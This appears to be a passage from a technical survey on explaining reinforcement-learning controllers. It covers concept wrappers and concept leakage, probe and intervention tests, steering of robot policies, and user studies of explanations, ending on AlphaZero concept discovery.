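The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the units' names are accurate. Suppose an engineer wraps Pensieve, which chooses among six bitrates, with six concept units. Training could make each unit output the old head's score for one bitrate, and the new head could pass the scores on. The wrapper would then act exactly like Pensieve, and every decision would pass through the concept units, but names such as "nearly full buffer" would not describe what the units compute. Training on concept labels helps prevent this, but how well it works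 depends on how strongly the labels constrain the units.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a unit carries information that its name does not cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. A unit may contain information about other concepts, beyond what the true labels would reveal, or it may contain extra information about the final answer. For a controller, the second form means that

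I(Ĉ; A) > I(C; A)

where C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the unit's value, A is the action and I is mutual information.

Leakage usually relies on the unit's exact value. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces it to "soft" labels, which are probabilities, rather than "hard" labels, which are only yes or no. Suppose a car keeps going if the score for doing so, 2.6, is higher than the score for braking. The braking score is four times the value of "close to cyclist", and the dashboard shows that concept whenever its value exceeds 0.5. On a dry road the value is 0.55, so the braking score is 2.2 and the car keeps going. On a wet road the value is 0.75, so the braking score is 3.0 and the car brakes. The dashboard shows "close to cyclist" both times, so it doesn't reveal that the wet road made the difference.

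How the two parts are trained affects the risk. If the final layer is trained on the true concept labels, its inputs contain no extra information. If it is trained on the classifier's probabilities, it can learn to use any extra information they contain. If both parts are trained together, the error in the final answer also adjusts the concept units, which can make them encode whatever improves that answer.

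Even accurate concepts can leak, meaning that their values carry information beyond the concept itself. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower performance. The paper's test starts with the concepts least related to the answer and trains two simple classifiers on them, one using the true labels and one using the model's concept values. If the model's values predict the answer much better than the true labels do, they contain extra information.

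*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a harsher test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. A model that relies only on the labelled concepts should then do no better than chance. A model with hard concepts stayed at or near chance. LF-CBM remained almost as accurate as with the true labels, because its final layer predicted the answer from the continuous concept values even though they no longer represented the named concepts.

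CW-Net's results fit this pattern. If the driving depended only on whether each named concept was present, concepts that are wrong nearly half the time should have made it noticeably worse. They did not, though this could have other explanations. The units' values might rank scenes well even though the cut-off for reporting a concept is too low, or most test scenes might be so easy that several trajectories would do. Training CW-Net on shuffled labels would help to decide between these explanations. If it still drove within 1% of the original, the names could not be what made the driving work.

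Hard concepts reduce leakage by limiting what the units can transmit. Ten yes-or-no units can take only 1,024 combinations, while ten decimal numbers can carry far more information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc bottleneck. Hard concepts can also discard information the controller needs, as the low CartPole scores of Raman and colleagues' concept policies suggest. When a wrapper performs as well as the original, some of its performance may therefore come from leakage, and blocking that leakage may bring back the loss the wrapper was meant to avoid.

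### A wrapper or a separate explainer?

An engineer can also train the concept classifier on the frozen features and keep using the original reward layer to make decisions. Kenny and colleagues describe a version of CW-Net that runs this way, in parallel with the planner, and used it for one of their road examples. This leaves the driving unchanged, but the displayed concepts play no part in the decision, so the claim that they directly determine the driving does not apply.

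Both the wrapper and the parallel version can mislabel a feature. With the wrapper, the engineer at least knows that the unit feeds into the decision and can investigate what it represents, whereas in the parallel version the planner may not use the feature at all.

The choice also depends on which system's behaviour needs explaining. A wrapper explains only its own decisions. If the original planner caused an incident before the wrapper was installed, the wrapper cannot establish why, because it might have chosen a different trajectory in the same scene. An explainer that uses the original planner's features is at least based on the network that made the decision.

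## How can one tell whether the controller uses what the explanation reads?

Agua matched about 98% of a streaming controller's choices, but an explainer can score that well by reading information that the controller contains but doesn't use. This can happen with any explainer that runs beside a controller and reads its embedding. Two kinds of test help determine whether the controller uses the information. A probe tests whether the embedding contains it, and an intervention changes the embedding to test whether the action changes too.

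### Training a probe on a frozen embedding

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a streaming controller represents the concept "the buffer is about to run out". The engineer runs the frozen controller in a simulator, records φ(s) at every step and labels each step yes or no. A linear probe turns the embedding into a probability:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ(s) + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p(s) is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Moving the embedding φ(s) in the direction of w raises the probe's output p(s).

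Labels often come from the simulator. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), small programs check facts such as whether a robot's gripper holds a bowl, and each recorded activation is paired with the facts at that moment. Neighbouring steps of a run are nearly identical, so splitting the steps at random puts near-copies of training examples in the test set. *MotionMEM* (2026) avoids this by assigning whole runs to five groups and predicting each group with a probe trained on the other four.

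A high probe score means that a linear model can extract the concept from the embedding, but the controller's head may not use it. Pensieve's head turns 128 numbers into six logits, and adding the same amount to all six leaves the bitrate probabilities unchanged. Only five independent differences between the logits matter, so the embedding can vary in at least 123 independent directions without affecting the bitrate. A probe could extract a concept perfectly from one of those directions.

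### What a good score has to beat

Before asking whether the controller uses a concept, the engineer has to check that the probe's score reflects the controller. One check is to train the same probe on the raw state. If it does equally well there, the encoder has not made the concept any easier to read. A second check is to train the probe on features from a copy of the network with random weights, to measure how much of the score comes from the network's structure rather than its training.

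The probe may also have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this in language models. In the real task, a probe labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model.

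In a control problem, the random labels have to belong to something that recurs. If every state got its own coin toss, no probe could predict the labels of new states, however good it was at memorising. An engineer could instead sort streaming states into a few hundred groups by buffer level, recent throughput and last bitrate, and give each group a fixed random answer. Here are some invented results for a concept that is present in half of all states:

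| Probe | What it reads | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Controller's embedding | 92% | 58% |
| Linear | Raw state | 84% | 54% |
| Linear | Embedding of an untrained copy | 86% | 57% |
| Two-layer network | Controller's embedding | 95% | 88% |

Training the controller raised the linear probe's score by only six points, from 86% on an untrained network to 92%. Guessing would score 50%. The untrained network already reaches 86% because a linear probe can extract more from its 128 random combinations of the inputs than from the 25 raw numbers. The two-layer probe scores highest, but its score is the weakest evidence about the controller because it does almost as well on meaningless labels.

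*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes Hewitt and Liang's control task because its best solution is a lookup table, which makes it a rather different problem from the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read an untrained network, so the result depends on the embedding as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore best used as a warning about overly powerful probes, though a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents it as a way to put probe accuracy in context.

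None of these checks rules out a probe that reads something merely correlated with the concept. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) probed robot policies trained only by imitation to test whether the activations revealed if an attempt would succeed. A probe could do well just by recognising easy tasks or late stages of a run, so the researchers compared only pairs of attempts at the same task and time step. The probe still ordered about 92% of the pairs correctly.

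Zhang and colleagues then let the probe choose among several actions that the policy proposed. The success rate on one task rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, although not every task improved. This shows that the information was useful, but it is not evidence that the policy was using it, because the probe would have had little to add if the policy had already been making full use of it.

For some purposes, it is enough that the information is present in the controller's internal features. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor a robot policy while it runs, and a monitor can give a correct warning from information that the policy ignores. An explanation of why the policy acted has to rely on information that the policy used.

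### Changing the activation

To test for use, the engineer changes the embedding along the probe's direction and lets the rest of the network run as usual:

φ′(s) = φ(s) + αw

Here α sets the strength of the change. The engineer should write down the expected result first. If the controller uses the concept "the buffer is about to run out", adding w should lower the bitrate, and subtracting w should raise it.

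This test doesn't change the controller's weights. Its effect lasts only while the engineer keeps adding αw, and the test can run on a copy in a simulator while the original continues to serve viewers. Adding αw counts as modifying the controller only if someone keeps doing it during normal operation.

At the last layer, the result follows from arithmetic. The head's scores become

W·φ(s) + b + αW·w

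where b is now the head's offsets. The change in the scores, αW·w, is the same in every state. If it adds the same amount to every action's score, the head ignores that direction entirely. At earlier layers, the effect depends on the state, so the engineer has to run the network to find out.

Adding a probe's vector to the embedding can change the action even if the controller ignores the concept the probe was trained to detect. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, φ₁ for falling throughput and φ₂ for a draining buffer, and the low bitrate's lead over the high one is 2φ₁ − 1, so the controller ignores the buffer. On most connections the two numbers rise together, so a probe trained to detect a draining buffer may weight both, giving w = (0.6, 0.8). Adding w raises the low bitrate's lead by 1.2, which changes the choice when φ₁ is zero. The engineer would conclude that the buffer matters,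 but the whole effect came through throughput. Training the probe on states where throughput collapses while the buffer is still full would move w towards (0, 1), and adding (0, 1) would leave the lead unchanged.

Interventions can also create activations that never occur naturally. If φ(s) normally varies by two units along w, moving it 20 units gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training, and the controller's response may not reflect its usual behaviour. Keeping the change within the range seen in real runs reduces this risk. It also helps to repeat the test with changes of the same size in random directions. If these alter the action just as often, the controller is reacting to the disturbance and not to the concept.

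A change to a controller's activations can look small and still make the controller fail. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced a robot policy's activations with reconstructions that averaged over 50 positions in the sequence of planned actions. The reconstructions preserved more than 95% of the variation in the signal they were trained to rebuild, but the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

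A controller may still use a concept even if removing one feature that encodes it has no effect. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the policy. They suggest that the policies store the same concept in several features, so the others can make up for the one removed.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

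*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually complete set of these tests. The paper studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network is model-free, meaning it was not given a simulator for trying out moves in advance. It has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board.

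Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might plan with two concepts. For each square, one is the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The labels come from the rest of the game, so the probes have to predict what the network will do.

The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 weights, which left little room for memorising. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Because most squares have the label "never", they measured performance by F1 score, averaged over the five answers, instead of accuracy. The averages below are for the second layer and are calculated from the scores they report for each answer.

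| Concept | Squares the probe reads | Network's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's next step | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Player's next step | 3 × 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The raw board is a weak baseline here because a probe on one square gets no information about the other 63, while the network's layers carry information between squares. An untrained copy of the network would be a fairer comparison. Still, researchers can use the method to reject a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten moves. Those probes took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 weights, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

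For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the network took the long route and still solved the level, so merely confusing it was not enough. They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, with five trained probes and five random ones scaled to a similar length.

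| Layer changed | Player takes long route: trained probe | Random probe | Box takes long route: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the network leave it. Without this comparison, 56.2% would look like much stronger evidence than it is. The other gaps are large, and in most cases the probes' directions clearly steer the network as predicted.

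A stricter test uses a separate set of 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The network fails all of them unless it gets extra time to compute before moving. Some of the interventions let it solve such levels without the extra time, which would be unlikely if they only damaged the network.

Changing a concept had the most effect in a different layer from the one where the concept was easiest to read. Probes for box pushes scored 0.93 on the second layer and 0.87 on the third, but interventions on the third layer succeeded more often. In the corridor levels, changing only the box concept in the second layer worked no better than using random vectors. An engineer who picks a layer by probe score alone could therefore explain the controller using a copy of the information that has little influence on its actions.

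Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the interventions, α. Success fell when α was too low or too high, and they attribute the drop at high α to activations outside the network's normal range. Choosing a strength that works is reasonable, provided the random vectors are tested at the same range of strengths.

### Matching units to movements

Probes need labels for a concept. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, instead search for single units whose activity resembles a measured movement, such as a robot's speed or turning rate. The idea comes from experiments in which neuroscientists stimulated parts of a monkey's brain and recorded which movements followed. The method has four steps:

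1. Run the trained controller for several episodes, recording every unit's activity and every movement of interest.
2. Convert each recording into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency in successive windows of 64 time steps.
3. For each movement, select the unit whose spectrogram differs least from the movement's own.
4. Set that unit to a chosen value while the controller runs, and watch what happens.

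The difference in the third step is

D(z, k) = Σ_d Σ_f [S_z(d, f) − S_k(d, f)]²

where S_z(d, f) is the strength of frequency f in window d for unit z, and S_k is the same for movement k. Spectrograms ignore timing within a window, so a unit that rises when the robot slows down can match as well as one that rises when it speeds up. The method recovers the sign from the average timing difference p at the strongest frequency:

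ρ = 1 − 2|p| / π

If the two signals rise together, p is 0 and ρ is 1. If one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1. The engineer then sets the unit to cρ and usually chooses c by trying several values.

Li and colleagues made a simulated two-legged robot crouch, walk on tiptoe and do a backflip by activating a few units at once, although its training had rewarded only moving forward. They also trained a driving controller on 50 mild traffic scenes and tested it on 20 harder ones. The controller completed 95% of the test drives with almost no safety violations when a person steered it through the selected units. Because the person contributed to that result, it measures how useful the controls are, not how well the method explains the controller.

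Matching alone cannot distinguish a unit that drives a movement from one that only registers it, because both follow the same rhythm. Stimulation can, and Li and colleagues rightly treat it as causal evidence. But the robot never does a backflip in normal operation. The backflip shows what the units can make the body do when someone forces them to unusual values. To explain ordinary walking, an engineer would need to make smaller changes within the units' normal range.

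### Robots that follow instructions

The newest work of this kind studies vision-language-action policies, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These policies provide the clearest examples so far of information that a network encodes but does not use to choose its output.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5–13.0%. Linear probes on two of these policies nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly. The probes read the activations for the instruction, which names the object, so a probe on the raw text would probably have done just as well.

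The policies made some use of language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, the success rate of a policy called π0.5 fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on one set of tasks. But the object named in the instruction rarely determined where the arm went. A likely reason is that robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so the policy can learn to infer the task from the picture, though Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

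Visual features can also make a probe's results misleading. In *ReSteer* (2026), once the robot's actions had changed the scene, probes could identify the task from the policy's visual features alone. A probe that seems to decode the instruction halfway through a task may instead be detecting the robot's visible progress.

Grant and colleagues found a similar gap in five policies. Probes identified the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy, but π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 trials when told not to do it. With no instruction, one policy succeeded in 96% of trials where the scene made the goal obvious, but in only 12% where it did not. An intervention can therefore have no effect simply because the controller does not need the concept in the states tested. For a streaming controller, the engineer should test the concept "the buffer is about to run out" in states where the choice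 of bitrate is close.

In their main intervention, the researchers recorded a policy's activations during one task and used them to replace its activations wholesale during another. In simulation, π0.5 then moved more like it did in the recorded task than in the current one 99.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% and 57.0% for two other policies. On a real arm, copying the activations made π0.5 perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size did so in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object by 10–15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

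Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed positions in space instead of as tasks such as "pick up the cup". Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers. They overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's movements, and on the real arm they also reused the random noise from the recording. This left so little computation to respond to the new scene that the arm could hardly do anything except repeat the recorded movement. An earlier layer might still represent the task more flexibly. In a more selective test, they edited only the activations at the instruction's position. This restored the right goal in four of five policies that had received no instruction, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

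Other researchers use interventions to improve or adjust behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) found internal directions related to how fast and which way the robot moves, and used them to steer policies in simulation and on a real arm. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a linear classifier to separate successful attempts from failures, then adds the classifier's weight vector to the policy's activations.

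Such steering can easily disrupt the task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a strong, constant push along a direction for height raised the arm but also drove it into the top of a microwave. Strong constant steering cut task success to as little as 1.8%, compared with about 71% when a feedback loop kept adjusting the strength. If the researchers had measured only the arm's height, the intervention would have seemed successful.

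A rise in task success is also hard to interpret. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studies a robot that sometimes writes out its reasoning before moving. Adding a direction found in its activations made it reason in 20–100% of cases, depending on the strength used, while random directions left the rate at 3% or below. This is good evidence that the direction affects whether the robot reasons. In real-world trials, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, but an operator switched the steering on only after seeing the robot fail, so some of the gain may come from the second chance and the operator's judgement. Repeating the trials with a random direction would show how much.

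### When an explanation looks strange

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* examines a controller for industrial air compressors in three ways. It tests the controller on hand-built situations, measures how sharply the output responds to small changes in each input, and uses SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to each decision. Air pressure and forecast demand mattered most, and the settings of individual compressors mattered less. The study takes this as a sign that the controller has learned something physically plausible.

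A sensible explanation is plausible for a controller that saves energy and respects its limits. For a barely trained controller, the same analysis might find that it responds mostly to the status of one compressor and almost ignores pressure. That result might be correct, since a barely trained controller may well respond to the wrong things, and a true explanation of a poor controller should look strange. If engineers accept sensible explanations as confirmation and dismiss odd ones as noise, their method can never reveal a fault.

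The explainer can also be the source of the oddity. The sensitivity measure in the compressor study averages the size of the gradient:

G_j = (1/N) Σᵢ |∂π(sᵢ)/∂s_j|

G_j depends on the units of input j. For example, recording pressure in millibars instead of bars, with the controller adjusted to match, would make its G_j a thousand times smaller without changing any decision. Inputs therefore need a common scale before their G_j values are compared.

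Hand-built situations can show whether the controller or the explainer is at fault. The engineer changes only the compressor's status and sees whether the controller reacts. If it does, the strange explanation reflects a real weakness in the controller. If it does not, even across a wide range of pressures and forecasts, the explainer is probably wrong. A recurrent controller like this one should be tested over several steps, because its memory may delay its reaction.

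Another test is to compare the explanations of different versions of a controller. If an explainer produces the same sensible explanation for a well-trained controller and a barely trained one that behaves quite differently, the explanation probably reflects the task rather than the controller.

### A sequence of checks

These steps apply to any explainer that reads a frozen embedding:

1. Train the same explainer on the raw state and on an untrained copy of the network, and test all versions on complete runs that none of them has seen.
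2. Repeat the training with fixed random labels. If the explainer still scores well, use a simpler one.
3. Collect states in which the concept and its usual companions come apart, such as a full buffer on a collapsing connection, and check that the explainer still gives the right answer.
4. Write down how the action should change, then shift the embedding along the explainer's direction at several strengths within the normal range. A predictor such as CrystalBox's has no single direction, but the gradient of its forecast with respect to φ(s) can take its place.
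5. Apply random shifts of the same length, and check that the controller still does the rest of its job competently under both kinds of shift.
6. Change the corresponding input in the simulator, one quantity at a time, and see whether the controller reacts in the same way. Investigate odd explanations like this before discarding them.
7. Retrain the explainer and repeat every check after each update of the controller. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every saved version of their network, because its behaviour, and with it the correct labels, kept changing. An old probe may go on giving confident answers after the direction it reads has come to mean something else.

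## Do these explanations help the people who rely on the controller?

A faithful explanation can still fail to help an operator, for instance because it takes too long to read, so its usefulness has to be tested with people. Researchers have run such tests on concept wrappers, prototype wrappers and explanations by reward component, mostly with driving tasks and games. They have also taught chess grandmasters ideas taken from a trained network.

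### What a test can measure

Someone who understands a controller should be able to predict its next action, such as the bitrate a streaming controller will choose. Predicting its failures is harder and usually matters more, since a person who always expects success may be right most of the time but will miss every failure.

Researchers can also check whether an explanation corrects a particular false belief, such as that a decision depends on the buffer when it depends on throughput. Joint performance is the measure closest to what an operator wants, because it shows whether the person and the controller together do the task better with the explanation than without it.

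Asking people whether they feel they understand a controller is easier than testing whether they do, but their answers may not reflect a real improvement in understanding. In two online studies by Septon and colleagues, explanations by reward component helped people identify a controller's priorities, but these people were no more confident or satisfied than others who had only watched clips of the controller's most important moments.

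People's feelings about a system can also mislead them. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 people in all, on a neural network that classifies images. People who saw similar examples as an explanation judged the network's mistakes to be more correct. The study tested a classifier, but an operator who finds a controller's errors reasonable is less likely to step in.

### Three stops on the road

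Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net, their concept wrapper, on a real self-driving car with a human driver behind the wheel. They describe three events in which the driver could easily misunderstand why the car had stopped.

In one case, the car stopped beside parked cars. From the stop alone, the driver could not tell whether the planner had mistaken the parked cars for traffic waiting ahead, the planner had reacted to something else, or another system had braked. A concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" suggests the first cause, so the driver can expect the same behaviour wherever cars are parked close to the lane.

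In another event, the car made a phantom stop, with nothing in its way. The driver blamed a traffic cone, but CW-Net's explanation was "approaching stopped vehicle". The difference matters because a driver who blames the cone will watch for cones and be unprepared when the car stops on a road without one. Removing the cone and driving past again would be an easy way to test the driver's explanation.

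In the third event, separate safety rules stopped the car for a cyclist. The stop looked like good driving, but the value of CW-Net's cyclist concept stayed below 1% throughout. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and that emergency braking took over when the car got too close. A driver who knows this can slow down or take manual control earlier near cyclists, and engineers can try to fix the planner.

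The cyclist test is the most valuable of the three because the car's behaviour showed no sign of a fault. A successful stop would normally make a driver trust the planner more. The low concept value alone would be weak evidence of a fault, since CW-Net missed about a quarter of the concepts present in its accuracy tests. The planned trajectory is much stronger evidence, and an engineer could have found the fault from that alone. The concept value adds a likely reason for the fault, that the planner did not register the cyclist.

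### Correcting the driver's mistake

Three events on the road are too few to show how much explanations help people in general, so Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 people based on those events. Some participants saw CW-Net's explanations and others saw a generic explanation. Everyone rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic one.

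The effect was large by the standards of such studies, with a Cohen's d of 1.58. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group, so the spread must have been about 1.3 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would agree less with the mistake than one from the other group about 87% of the time.

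However, this effect comes from three staged events, chosen because the obvious interpretation was wrong. On an ordinary drive, most stops have the cause they seem to have, so there are fewer misunderstandings for an explanation to correct. The concepts had a precision of only 23% in the preprint's tests, so on such drives they might even create false beliefs about the road.

The study also measured whether people gave up a wrong belief, which is not quite the same as learning the right one. Any specific explanation that contradicted the driver, even a false one, might have lowered agreement. A third group that saw plausible but incorrect concepts would have shown how much of the effect depends on the explanation being true. The study did not measure accidents either.

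After the work on correcting people's beliefs, larger online studies tested whether CW-Net's explanations helped people predict what the car would do. MIT News reports that these studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas and that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. The Rundown AI's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes a separate study of 99 people in which predictions improved even during surprising events. It also reports that a person was driving the car during the public-road recordings, so the planner's choices did not affect what happened next. It is still unknown whether CW-Net prevents crashes.

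### Prototype wrappers

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah compared PW-Net, which explains actions through example states, with standard explanation methods and with unexplained controllers. People who used PW-Net performed better at the task, and their trust was better calibrated. Calibrated trust is high where the controller works and low where it fails, which makes it more useful than a general rise in trust.

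Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study in 2026 with prototypes that their method had selected automatically. They showed two groups of 25 people 20 scenes from Car Racing. In ten scenes, on the standard track, the car drove safely. In the other ten, from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, the car failed. One group saw the prototypes, and the other read that no explanation was available. Both groups rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

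The groups gave similar ratings for the standard scenes. For the modified ones, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate safety, while the prototype group's ratings were closer to the truth. Vamshi and Yang report no significance test or effect size for this difference, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence from 25 people per group is.

The wording of the control condition may also have widened the gap. People in that condition were told that the car had learned from millions of simulations, which could have made them more optimistic about an unfamiliar road. A neutral description would have been a better comparison.

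Every familiar scene in the test was safe and every unfamiliar one was unsafe, so people could do well by rating a scene as dangerous whenever it looked unlike the prototypes. That rule is sensible, and helping people apply it has some value. But the test cannot show whether prototypes help people tell which unfamiliar roads the car can handle, because it included no unfamiliar scenes where the car drove safely.

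People also rated how well each prototype represented its action. The automatic prototypes scored about as high as hand-picked ones for acceleration and slightly lower for the other actions. These ratings measure plausibility, because people judged the pictures without seeing how the network used them.

### Reward components and mental models

The most detailed evidence concerns controllers that learn a separate value for each part of the reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people who were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent must repeatedly attack one of the objects on a map. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends or taking damage.

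Each person saw the same 14 decisions. They first predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with the explanation for their group:

- The control group saw only the action and the score.
- The saliency group saw heat maps of the inputs that most affected the agent's predictions.
- The rewards group saw bars showing the future reward of each type that the agent expected from each action.
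- The last group saw both.

Afterwards, everyone described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005), but the groups with only one explanation did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

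Part of the advantage may come from the instructions. Participants could earn a quarter of the basic score by stating that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who said so had seen the bars. The tutorial had described the bars as predictions of the agent's future score, which nearly gives the answer.

Eight people noticed a subtle fault in the agent, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent expected large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned to expect them while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random, and it still expected them after the random attacks stopped. CrystalBox would miss this kind of mistaken expectation, which Yau and colleagues also found in their blackjack agent. But only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars noticed the fault.

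### Where more explanation made things worse

The results were much less favourable when people had to predict the controller's actions. They predicted each action before seeing its explanation, so the test measured what they had learned from earlier decisions. No group improved during the session, and the best explanation varied from one decision to the next.

At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, and a control participant predicted this for that reason. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and rejected the simple answer. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.

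Explanations also helped little when the agent did something counterintuitive. At two decisions, it attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and no group did better than guessing. Everyone in the rewards group got one of these wrong, possibly because the reward bars did not show that the agent's own health mattered. But on maps with an enemy tank, where people often misjudged the agent's priorities, those who saw reward bars were consistently more accurate than those who did not.

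In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) used the same experiment to measure mental effort. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. Seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of the time each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants usually had eight minutes per decision, much longer than a driver would have.

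Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand. This would spare people who don't need them, but it would not have helped the driver in the cyclist test, who had no reason to ask why the car had stopped.

### Identifying what an agent values

Septon and colleagues gave people a narrower task: judging which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it prioritised neither. After screening, 127 people judged four agents driving on a simulated motorway, and 159 judged three agents playing Pac-Man. Only some groups saw reward bars. The scenes showed either random moments or moments when the choice of action greatly affected the expected return.

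Reward bars improved the answers in both studies. Choosing important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and combining the two methods was no better overall than reward bars alone. The combination looked more promising when an agent's preferences were close:

| What people saw | Motorway: speed over lane changes | Pac-Man: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% correct | 12% correct |
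| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Reward bars therefore raised people's accuracy above chance in the motorway case, but no group beat chance in the Pac-Man case. This is probably because each bar shows the total reward of one type that the agent expects. A maze contains many pills and few ghosts, so the two bars can be almost equal even if the agent values each ghost far more than each pill. The bars are accurate, but they don't show how much the agent values each item, which is what people were trying to judge.

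Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars, since the bars show an agent's priorities almost directly. Their results are less informative about whether people could predict an agent's next move, a task on which Anderson and colleagues found uneven benefits.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Sometimes the controller is better at the task than any person, and people want to learn from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and plays far above human level. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for concepts in the trained network's activations, without changing the network or deciding in advance what the concepts should be.

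They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed on the best move. The stronger version would be expected to take about 68% of the points in a match against the weaker one, so these positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for a vector v that separated the two:

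minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the preferred and inferior lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, keeps the concept simple by setting most entries to zero. As written, an all-zero vector would satisfy the conditions, so a working version has to require some positive gap. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

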